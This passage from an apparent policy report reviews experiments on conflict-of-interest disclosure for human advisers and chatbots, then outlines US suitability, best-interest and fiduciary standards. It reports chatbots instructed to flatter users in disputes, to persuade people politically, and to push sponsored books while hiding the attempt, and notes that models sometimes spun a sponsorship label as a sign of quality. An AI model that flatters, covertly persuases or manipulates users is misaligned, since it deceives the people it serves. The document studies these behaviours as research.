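
When the loans cost the same, about 60 per cent of the people who saw the disclosure still picked one of them. Roughly 75 to 90 per cent of these people picked the loan without a disclosed payment. Perhaps they mistook the payment for an extra cost, or took it as a warning about the loan. No broker was present, so they could reject the loan with the disclosed payment without offending anyone.

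Lacko and Pappalardo simplified the forms, which made people more likely to notice the disclosure than they would be in a real application. The experiment therefore measured the disclosure's effect on people who read it, and the effect on the whole market would probably be smaller. Lacko and Pappalardo preferred clearer information about each loan's total cost, which borrowers need to compare loans.

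The proposal would also have treated similar sellers differently. A bank lending directly could charge the same interest rate and earn as much from the loan without disclosing anything. Rules for chatbots could create the same problem if only some chatbots had to carry a sycophancy warning, because users might switch to one that agreed with them just as often but carried no warning.

Disclosure can harm honest advisers too. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, asked 374 Americans to choose between two lotteries, described as portfolios. Portfolio A was worth $17 on average and portfolio B $13. A "financial advisor" recommended portfolio A in writing. For half the participants, the message also disclosed that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they chose A.

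In Sah and Feiler's study, the advice was good and served both parties. Yet disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest raised the share of people who wanted a different adviser next time from 14 to 33 per cent and lowered the share who chose the better portfolio from 93 to 85 per cent. The effect was just as clear among people who could see every possible outcome and judge the recommendation for themselves. Sah and Feiler conclude that people think less of an adviser merely for having a conflict of interest, however good the advice.

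Across six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler found two things that could limit this penalty. Participants were more forgiving if they learned that the conflict arose from something outside the adviser's control. An adviser could also gain trust by recommending an option that cost the adviser money. In Sah and Feiler's example, an emergency doctor advised against a scan for a girl after a minor car accident, although her father was demanding one. The doctor pointed out that doing the scan would have brought in extra pay.

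A sponsored AI assistant might gain trust in the same way if it disclosed its sponsor and then recommended a competitor's product. An assistant that always recommended its sponsor's product would give users no such evidence that they could trust it, even when that product was the best one.

### What happens outside the laboratory

The best field evidence comes from *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), which reports a trial of 1,903 patients at a large American academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned some patients to receive a disclosure of these earnings in their appointment reminder. Some versions also explained the risks of such relationships, their benefits, or both.

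Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointments. Among the 867 patients who later completed a survey, those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctors' financial relationships but did not trust the doctors or the hospital significantly less. Explaining the risks or benefits made no significant difference. Only 6 per cent of patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

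Open Payments, a US federal programme that publishes what companies pay to doctors, had a small effect on trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compares states where disclosure was new with three states that already had disclosure laws. After publication began, trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points more in the first group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), or roughly 2 per cent of the earlier average of about 15 points. The estimate depends on a comparison group of only 144 people. Respondents trusted their own doctors about 5 points more than the profession as a whole, which fits the earlier evidence that people seldom suspect their own doctor.

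These results help to assess Cain and Banker's argument that disclosure succeeds mainly in experiments that make lies unrealistically easy to identify. Cain and Banker do, however, treat the extra compliance in the die-roll experiments as a real danger of disclosure.

The first five die-roll experiments are at least as artificial as those that Cain and Banker criticise, because choosers had a full list of the prizes and could see that the advice was bad. They also show that people who recognise bad advice do not always reject it, since most choosers rated die A as more attractive and then took die B. The sixth experiment made the advice harder to judge, but advisers still knew which die they preferred. Choosers faced much less uncertainty than a patient whose doctor sincerely believes in a treatment.

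The hospital trial supports Cain and Banker in one respect. Patients learned about the conflict, but this did not make them noticeably more suspicious of their doctors. The trial offers no evidence that disclosure makes patients more compliant. It was unlikely to find any, because patients received the disclosure by post before the appointment and the researchers measured attendance, knowledge and trust, not whether patients followed their doctor's advice. The surgeons did disclose their bias in person, and their patients were more likely to have surgery, but that comparison was not randomised.

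Outside the laboratory, there is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure often does little than that it backfires. To test properly whether it backfires, researchers would have to randomise in-person disclosure by real advisers and record what their clients decided.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

If recipients comply because an adviser is watching, a regulator might change how recipients receive the disclosure or where they make the decision. Sah and colleagues tested several such remedies. The table shows the share of choosers who chose the worse die after an adviser with a conflict of interest recommended it. In the middle column, the adviser disclosed the conflict and watched them choose.

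| Remedy | Adviser disclosed and watched | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice from the researchers | 84% | 52% |
| The same, and choosers knew the adviser was aware of it | 92% | 72% |
| The same, and choosers knew the adviser was unaware of it | 92% | 47% |
| Chance to reconsider after the adviser left | 88% | 50% |
| Choice made only after the adviser left | 88% | 59% |

Disclosure by a third party reduced compliance without significantly changing trust. Choosers had the same information about the adviser's incentive but felt less pressure to satisfy it. They complied least when they knew that the adviser was unaware of the notice, probably because the adviser could not then interpret a refusal as a reaction to the conflict of interest. In the second medical scenario, a disclosure on a sheet of paper from the receptionist likewise caused less insinuation anxiety than one the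 law required the doctor to make, but more than no disclosure.

Privacy only partly solved the problem. When choosers made their decision after the adviser had left, 59 per cent took the worse die if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15 per cent if the adviser had kept it hidden. Some of the pressure may have remained because advisers would still learn the choice a few days later, from whether they received a gift voucher.

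The chance to reconsider, a form of cooling-off period, seems to have worked better. Of the choosers who had taken the worse die in front of an adviser who disclosed the conflict, 43 per cent changed their minds once the adviser had left. The remaining difference between disclosure (50 per cent) and no disclosure (28 per cent) was not significant, but this comparison involved only 49 people. Reconsidering was also unusually easy, because the researchers showed people the list of prizes again and asked for a new decision, whereas a client who has signed a contract has to remember the deadline and act without being asked.

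A second opinion can help people discount biased advice as well as resist pressure, but in the experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, it worked properly only under the nearly perfect conditions described earlier. Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew their clients might consult someone else.

### Pressure from a machine

All of these experiments used human advisers, or presented the adviser as human, so we can only infer how the results apply to chatbots. There are good reasons to expect less insinuation anxiety with a machine. A chatbot has no reputation among the user's friends and no salary that depends on the user's decision. The user can close the window without explanation and decide elsewhere, and the system will normally receive no information about the decision. A banner above the chat is also more like a notice from a third party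 than a confession by the adviser. Much the same conditions reduced compliance in the die-roll experiments.

Sah and Feiler's first experiment provides some indirect support. Participants received written advice online from someone they never met, and disclosure made them less likely to follow it. If people can easily reject a human adviser at a distance, they should find it at least as easy to reject a program. The comparison is imperfect because the advice was good, and participants who rejected it made themselves worse off.

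Knowing that a machine cannot take offence may not remove the awkwardness, however. In the private version of the die-roll experiment, disclosure still had a large effect even though the adviser had already left and the chooser would probably never see that person again. People seem able to feel obliged to an adviser who is no longer there, and some might feel the same way after using a chatbot.

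The risk is probably greatest with companion chatbots. A user who asks a general assistant about savings accounts can ignore the recommendation and never mention it again. A companion that remembers earlier conversations may ask the next day whether the user took its advice, and a user who feels attached to it might find it hard to admit that they didn't. If the companion had recommended a sponsor's product and disclosed that the sale would help keep the service running, the user might also take the disclosure as a request for help. California addresses a cruder form of this pressure by restricting purchases presented as necessary to maintain a child's relationship with a chatbot.

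The wording and position of a notice could affect how much pressure the user feels. A banner that says "The company earns a commission on this product" gives the user the necessary information without making the chatbot seem needy. A chatbot that says "I should tell you that I earn something if you buy this" in its own reply comes closer to what the man on the ferry said. An operator that wanted to avoid social pressure would choose the banner. Researchers could compare the two versions using the same recommendation, both with a new chatbot and with one that users had talked to for weeks.

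The panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety pressure people to accept advice they would rather reject. But sycophantic advice usually supports what the user already wants to do or believe, so the user may have no wish to reject it. Someone told that they were right in a quarrel, for example, does not need social pressure to agree.

In the die-roll experiments, disclosure lowered trust without protecting choosers. The AI label in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues similarly lowered trust without protecting participants from sycophancy. But these participants read a reply on a screen, with no adviser watching, so fear of giving offence is unlikely to explain the result.

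A more likely obstacle is that users may make an exception for their own chatbot, as patients do for their own doctors. A user may accept that chatbots often flatter people and still believe that this chatbot, in this quarrel, agreed for good reasons. A general warning doesn't rule out that belief because it contains no information about the particular case. The blog experiments suggest that people resist a message better when they have to think about the notice. For personal advice, an operator might go further and, before the chatbot gives its opinion, ask the user to describe the quarrel as the other person would. The user would then have to consider at least one objection that a sycophantic reply might leave out.

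## Trials of labels and warnings on chatbots

Most trials of notices on live chatbots date from 2026, and the results of two of the largest seem to conflict. In one, a warning about sycophancy lowered people's trust in a chatbot but did not detectably change how they judged their own conduct. In the other, a notice about a chatbot's aim roughly halved the chatbot's influence on political opinions.

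### Four banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had been in an ambiguous dispute, such as one over leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed their dispute with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the chat window. One version had no banner. The other three displayed a banner throughout the chat, with either the identity label ("This chatbot is AI, not human"), the warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the longer warning that also mentioned harms.

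All four groups used the same sycophantic chatbot. It had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and to suggest no action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one. Because no group used a candid chatbot, the experiment could measure what a banner changed, but not how far the sycophantic chatbot had swayed people or whether the warning would have made them unfairly suspicious of a candid one.

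The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, as Cohen's d. The last two rows include 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Identity label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
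| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The identity label had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but neither significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for.

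A non-significant result does not rule out a useful effect. Ibrahim and colleagues set the smallest effect of interest in advance at d = 0.15, roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale for feeling in the right. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval for its effect stayed below 0.15 in the helpful direction (feeling less in the right or more willing to make amends).

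On the rounded figures, only two of the six comparisons clearly pass this test. Both concern willingness to repair, where the interval's upper end is 0.14 for the identity label and 0.09 for the warning with harms. The identity label's interval for feeling in the right ends at 0.15, which is too close to judge from rounded figures. The other three intervals end between 0.17 and 0.20, so they are compatible with no effect or with a small but worthwhile one. With about 650 people in each group, the intervals extended about 0.11 either side of the estimate, so a label could pass only if its estimated benefit was below about 0.04.

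Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot more than they reduce its influence. The results on repair support this conclusion, but it is less secure for feeling in the right. The shorter warning had almost the same estimated effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11) as on feeling in the right (−0.08), though only the first was significant.

The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely. A warning that halved the difference Cheng and colleagues found between sycophantic and critical chatbots would change feeling in the right by about 0.3, well outside both intervals. It would change willingness to repair by only about 0.12, and the results rule out a benefit of that size for the warning that mentioned harms but not for the shorter one.

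Researchers have also studied inoculation, which means warning people about a form of manipulation before they encounter it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work on this by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI can cause in political discussions.

### A chatbot with a declared aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule for chatbots began to apply. Participants rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which used a version of GPT-5.6, represented a campaign for the policy and argued from facts and expert opinion.

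One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person. A third saw the same card with a highlighted box, which said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and named the position it would defend. Below the box, the card quoted the instructions. Participants who saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds, and banners in the chat window repeated the card's main point.

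Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 with the identity label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The chatbot's software had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't have adjusted its arguments to the notice. The intent disclosure must have changed how people reacted to those arguments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide stronger evidence against identity labels than Ibrahim and colleagues could. They had set 3.7 points as the smallest difference that mattered, and the label's estimated effect was close to zero, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. Of the people shown the label, 98 per cent correctly remembered it, so few could have missed it.

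The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In the group that saw no notice, 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30 per cent of the group falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more. In their messages, 15.5 per cent used phrases of disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5 per cent of those who saw only the identity label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, though they were not significantly angrier. Their disapproval could give a campaign a reason to stop hiding its aims. Disclosure rules have improved the behaviour of human advisers in this way.

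The intent disclosure left half of the chatbot's influence in place. One reason is that a fifth of the people who saw it could not correctly recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the change in opinion by 8.6 points among those who took it in. Some of the remaining change may have been reasonable, because people can learn from an argument even when they know its purpose.

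### Other labels and political warnings

Information about who or what produced a message has had little effect in other experiments too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which talking to a language model weakened false beliefs whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that varying the country people believed a model came from didn't change how persuasive it was.

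A warning about what language models can do has worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a chatbot about housing policy or another political topic, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that an operator can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot then argued against the participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60).

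In the second experiment, which had 1,216 participants, one group read the general warning and also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for. The general warning alone reduced the change by 3.2 points and the fuller warning reduced it by 3.5, but the difference between them was far from significant. Both confidence intervals ran from about zero to nearly 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from telling people the chatbot's side. No group learned the chatbot's side without also reading the general warning.

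Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI as a whole. This finding and the apparently opposite one from Ibrahim and colleagues can both be true. Ibrahim's participants rated the chatbot they had just used, and people can distrust one chatbot without changing their opinion of the technology.

Warnings can also make people less receptive to good arguments. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their political party made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive, and so less effective at correcting the misconception. A regulator therefore can't judge a warning only by how much persuasion it prevents.

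### Sponsorship notices in chatbots

Notices about advertising most closely resemble the disclosures that human advisers make about commissions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

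The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
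| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The notices may have helped somewhat, but even a reduction of about 12.5 points would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single randomised trial, because Salvi and colleagues collected the data without labels in January 2026 and the data with labels in February.

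A label on a sponsored book gave people no information about how the chatbot treated the other books. The models often described unsponsored books flatly or added caveats to them. In the researchers' analysis, these two tactics predicted people's choices better than any form of praise for the sponsored books. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the analysis can't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

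Participants could swap their chosen book for $1, and most did. When the researchers then explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels. Salvi and colleagues think these people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

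In the same data, the models used almost the same tactics with and without the labels. This early evidence shows little sign of moral licensing, although disclosure did make many human advisers more biased. However, the models occasionally presented the sponsorship as evidence of a book's quality or relevance. An operator that wanted a notice to work would have to prevent this, because the chatbot can explain away a label in the next sentence.

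Some users don't notice a label. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers put personalised advertising into a chatbot's replies and added a disclosure modelled on Google's label for sponsored search results. Of the 60 people who could have seen the disclosure, 29 didn't notice it, 27 noticed it but didn't click, and 4 clicked for more information. Some participants objected once they recognised the advertising in the text, and asked the chatbot to leave it out.

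### Why some notices work better than others

A notice seems to need to tell people something new to work, but that isn't enough. Identity labels tell most chatbot users what they already know. But the sycophancy warnings did give people some new information, since their trust fell, and the bookshop labels identified sponsored products that people would otherwise have missed.

Wording may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner said that the chatbot "may agree" with users who are wrong, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card said that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion. Users who read "may" can decide that the warning doesn't apply to them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

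Orchinik and Rand's results complicate this explanation, because their general warning was also about what models can do, and it worked. Their participants read that a chatbot might push one side and then usually talked to one that argued against them, so perhaps the warning worked because they could see the bias during the conversation. Users who think they behaved well in a quarrel are less likely to see a chatbot's agreement as a sign of bias, because it looks like good judgement to them.

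The political chatbots also mostly argued for positions that people had some reason to resist. Someone who opposes a policy has a reason to look for flaws in the case for it and probably knows some objections already. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who initially strongly supported the policy argued back less than people who had been neutral, by about a point on a seven-point scale. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, so they are all in the position of those supporters. But the intent disclosure increased arguing back by a similar amount whatever people had thought of the policy, which suggests that a strong enough notice could make people question a chatbot that agrees with them.

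People may find it harder to discount comforting words about themselves than a stranger's campaign. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings they tested did not change those feelings. They cite earlier research in which flattery continued to influence people who recognised it as insincere. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some users became more sceptical of a chatbot once they noticed its sycophancy, while others accepted the sycophancy or even liked it. One user described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

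The researchers also presented their notices differently. A ten-second card with quoted instructions is harder to ignore than a banner. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the identity label had its own card and still failed, but a sycophancy warning might work better on a card.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in several respects at once. It would help to test a definite statement that the system was set up to take the user's side, which none of these trials included. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, such a notice would have been true: "This chatbot has instructions to treat your behaviour as justified, whatever you did." If people who read it became more willing to apologise, the weakness would lie in the vague wording of current warnings. If they trusted the chatbot less but still felt just as much in the right, the explanation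 based on comfort would look stronger.

Most companies could not honestly use that sentence, because their chatbots learned to agree from ratings and have no such instruction. The nearest equivalent would be a notice giving a measured rate, such as (with an invented figure) that the chatbot sided with the user in eight out of ten test quarrels where independent readers had blamed the user. Users could then estimate how biased the chatbot is.

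### Notices that people see every day

The experiments on notices measured reactions within a single session, when the notice was new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of an intent disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. Daily users of a chatbot might see the same banner hundreds of times a year, and New York's reminders for companion chatbots will repeat every three hours in a long conversation.

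Habituation matters less for an identity label, which has little effect to begin with. But if people get used to a notice that works, its benefit may not last beyond the first week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so they could not measure whether the disclosure would have made people ignore the campaign altogether. In ordinary use, people may most often respond to such a notice by leaving, but they are less likely to leave an assistant they rely on for other things.

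Researchers could test whether users stop noticing warnings over time by reusing the design of the three-week trial described earlier, in which people had 12 conversations with the same chatbot. They could show one group a fixed warning every time and another group a warning only when the chatbot was about to take sides in a dispute, then compare the groups' reactions at the end. The occasional warning might stay noticeable for longer because it would relate to a specific reply.

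### Teaching people to use chatbots

Some researchers have tried to teach people about AI before they use it, with mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested solution from ChatGPT. Half the suggestions were wrong. Before starting, some students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a brief introduction.

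Students who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, which was not a significant difference. But they rejected 37 per cent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, which was a significant difference. Averaged across wrong and correct suggestions, they responded correctly about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for the other group. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes.

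Puppart and Aru's sample was very small, and they excluded five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group. They also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance on other AI systems. However, the research centre TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes a similar problem in experiments by Peters and Scharlau, where encouraging people to distrust an AI that helped them classify images tended to make their performance worse.

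A sycophantic chatbot poses an additional difficulty because the user's own mistakes shape its advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for surviving an emergency, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people included in their first ranking, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended.

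Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then received general tips on writing prompts. The other learned to watch for the chatbot agreeing with them, to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence. After this second training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it repeated the user's wrong items about as often as before, and this group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

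Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compared two kinds of prompting advice and did not test whether a warning helps. The result still suggests that knowing what to ask for helps only partly once the user's mistakes are in the conversation. A longer course might help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

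### Changing the chatbot instead

Developers can change what a chatbot says directly, instead of teaching people to write neutral prompts. The AISI researchers who found that chatbots flatter assertions more than questions applied this result by asking the model to turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. "I was right to cancel the trip" would become "Was the user right to cancel the trip?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and users would not have to read or remember anything.

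Changing a chatbot's behaviour has also had much larger effects on people than adding a notice. In the bookshop experiment, 26.8 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first but had no instruction to promote them, compared with 61.2 per cent when it was instructed to promote them. This difference of 34 percentage points is six times the estimated effect of the warning and labels. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings had much less effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right than switching to a critical chatbot did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

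The second comparison exaggerates what a sensible redesign could achieve, because no company should sell an adviser that always treats its users as in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest gentler changes, such as presenting several perspectives or asking questions that help users think through a dispute. The neutral chatbot in the three-week trial was instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, but its measured advantages over the sycophantic version were small or absent.

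To compare the remedies fairly, researchers could have people discuss real quarrels with a sycophantic chatbot, the same chatbot with a warning, or one designed to ask about the other person's point of view, and then record who had apologised a few weeks later. They would also need to let people choose which version to keep using, because a better adviser helps little if its users leave for one that flatters them.

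## Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty: evidence from financial advice

A company that profits when its chatbot agrees with users has little reason to redesign it unless customers or the law give it one. American law has long set standards for financial advice itself, as well as requiring disclosure. Economists have studied what happens when those standards become stricter and when governments ban commissions.

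### Three American standards

US law distinguishes between brokers, who make money by selling investments and carrying out trades, and investment advisers, who charge for advice. Many firms do both, and the legal standard depends on which role they are playing at the time.

The least demanding of the three is the **suitability standard**, under which a recommendation must fit the client's circumstances but need not be the best available. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees American brokers. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* divides the duty into three parts:

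- **Reasonable-basis suitability.** The broker must understand the investment and reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors.
- **Customer-specific suitability.** The broker must reasonably believe that it suits this customer, given such things as age, finances, tax status, goals and willingness to take risks.
- **Quantitative suitability.** A series of trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each would be suitable alone. Suppose a broker moves a client's $50,000 into a new fund four times in a year, at a cost of 3 per cent each time. The client pays about $6,000 and needs a return of roughly 12 per cent just to break even.

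Brokers cannot disclaim these duties. But since 30 June 2020 the suitability rule has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest. The suitability rule now matters mostly for institutional customers and as a baseline for comparison.

Regulation Best Interest is a **best-interest standard**. It applies when a broker recommends securities, or a type of account, to someone investing for personal or family purposes. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and must not put the broker's own interest first. According to the text in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, this involves four obligations:

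- **Disclosure.** The broker must give the customer, in writing, all the important facts about fees, services and conflicts of interest, before or at the time of the recommendation.
- **Care.** The broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm must have written policies to disclose or eliminate its conflicts, and to reduce any incentive for individual brokers to put themselves or the firm ahead of the customer. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling particular securities within a limited period.
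- **Compliance.** The firm must have, and enforce, written policies designed to make sure that it follows the whole rule.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation Best Interest defines a conflict as an interest that might influence a broker "consciously or unconsciously", so it covers bias that advisers do not notice in themselves. But it leaves firms a good deal of freedom. According to the SEC's compliance guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a firm may still sell only its own products and pay its brokers for selling them, as long as it does not offer short-term incentives to sell particular securities.

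Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act does not define the duty, and courts and regulators have defined it over time. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, advisers must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's goals, and must keep monitoring the client's investments if the relationship is ongoing. Under the duty of loyalty, they must not put their own interests above the client's, and must either eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

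A client and an adviser can agree to limit the service, for example to a single financial plan, but the client cannot waive the adviser's fiduciary duty. That duty covers the whole relationship, whereas a broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest applies to each recommendation. SEC staff nevertheless write in their *Staff Bulletin* on the duties of care that the two standards "generally yield substantially similar results" for ordinary investors.

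### One client and two funds

The results differ in the following example. A client has $50,000 to invest for 20 years and can tolerate stock market swings. Fund A charges 1.5 per cent a year and Fund B charges 1.0 per cent, the figures used in an example in the National Law Review's *Best Interest Standard of Care for Advisors #31*. Whoever gives the advice earns $1,500 if the client buys Fund A and $500 for Fund B, which the fund companies pay out of their charges.

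If both funds earn 6 per cent a year before charges, the client will end up with about $120,600 in Fund A or $132,700 in Fund B. Choosing Fund A costs the client about $12,100. The table shows whether each standard allows the adviser to recommend Fund A, assuming the adviser makes any disclosures the standard requires.

| Situation | Suitability | Regulation Best Interest | Fiduciary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
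| The funds differ only in cost | Usually, unless the commission was the reason | No | No |
| Fund A has a feature that justifies the extra cost for this client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm offers only Fund A | Yes, if it suits the client | Only if it is in the client's best interest | Only if it is in the client's best interest |
| The firm adds Fund B five years after the client bought Fund A | No duty to review | No duty to review, unless the firm agreed to | Duty to review, if the relationship is continuing |

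The first row shows the main difference between suitability and the other two standards. Both funds suit the client, and the suitability rule doesn't generally require a broker to compare them. FINRA explains in its published answers about the rule that brokers need not recommend the least expensive investment. But they may not put their own interests first, and regulators have found violations where a broker preferred a product because it paid a larger commission. So a broker who picks Fund A for the extra $1,000 breaks the suitability rule too, but a regulator has to establish that motive. A broker who never looked at Fund B would probably not be found in violation.

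Under Regulation Best Interest, brokers can no longer defend a recommendation by saying they did not look at alternatives. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release that adopted the rule, describes comparing reasonably available alternatives as a key improvement on the suitability rule, which required a comparison only in certain cases, such as when a fund came in several versions with different charges. The broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that something other than the commission justifies Fund A's extra cost, but need not study every fund on the market or find the single best one. Someone else can then examine the reasons for the recommendation instead of trying to prove the broker's motives, which is hard to do.

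Cost is only one consideration under each of the standards. Recommending Fund B merely because it is cheap, without considering the client's needs, would also violate Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty. When the SEC proposed the regulation, it took the view that if two funds cost the client the same and serve the client equally well, the broker could recommend the one that pays the broker more.

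In the third row, a firm with a narrow product range can avoid the comparison with Fund B, because it only has to consider products it offers. It must tell the client that its range is limited, and it can't use the limit to justify a recommendation that is bad for the client. But a fund can be a reasonable choice when the firm offers nothing better, so its client might still end up $12,100 worse off than a client of a firm that offers Fund B.

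The last row shows where brokers and investment advisers differ. Suppose the client has held Fund A for five years when the firm adds Fund B. Switching then would leave the client with about $129,500 after 20 years, almost $9,000 more than keeping Fund A, assuming the switch incurs no taxes or charges. A broker may say nothing, but an investment adviser with a continuing relationship has a duty to notice.

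Monitoring costs money, though. If the investment adviser charges 0.75 per cent a year on top of Fund B's 1.0 per cent, the client will finish with about $114,900, which is less than the $120,600 from buying the expensive fund through a broker and getting no further advice. The stricter standard therefore does not guarantee a better result for a client who needs little continuing advice. The SEC treats the choice of account as a recommendation in its own right, and warns that paying a continuing fee may not be in the interest of someone who plans to buy an investment and hold it.

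### What disclosure achieves under each standard

The suitability rule does not itself require brokers to disclose their commissions, and disclosing one would not make an unsuitable investment suitable. Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker must disclose the $1,500 and also meet a duty of care. In its proposal for the regulation, the SEC considered nearly the same case as the one in the table's first row. It concluded that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities would breach the duty of care even if the broker had disclosed the higher cost and had policies to reduce the conflict.

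Disclosure matters most under the fiduciary duty of loyalty. If the adviser properly explains the $1,500 and the client consents, the conflict itself does not breach the duty. But disclosure and consent do not remove the adviser's obligation to give advice in the client's best interest.

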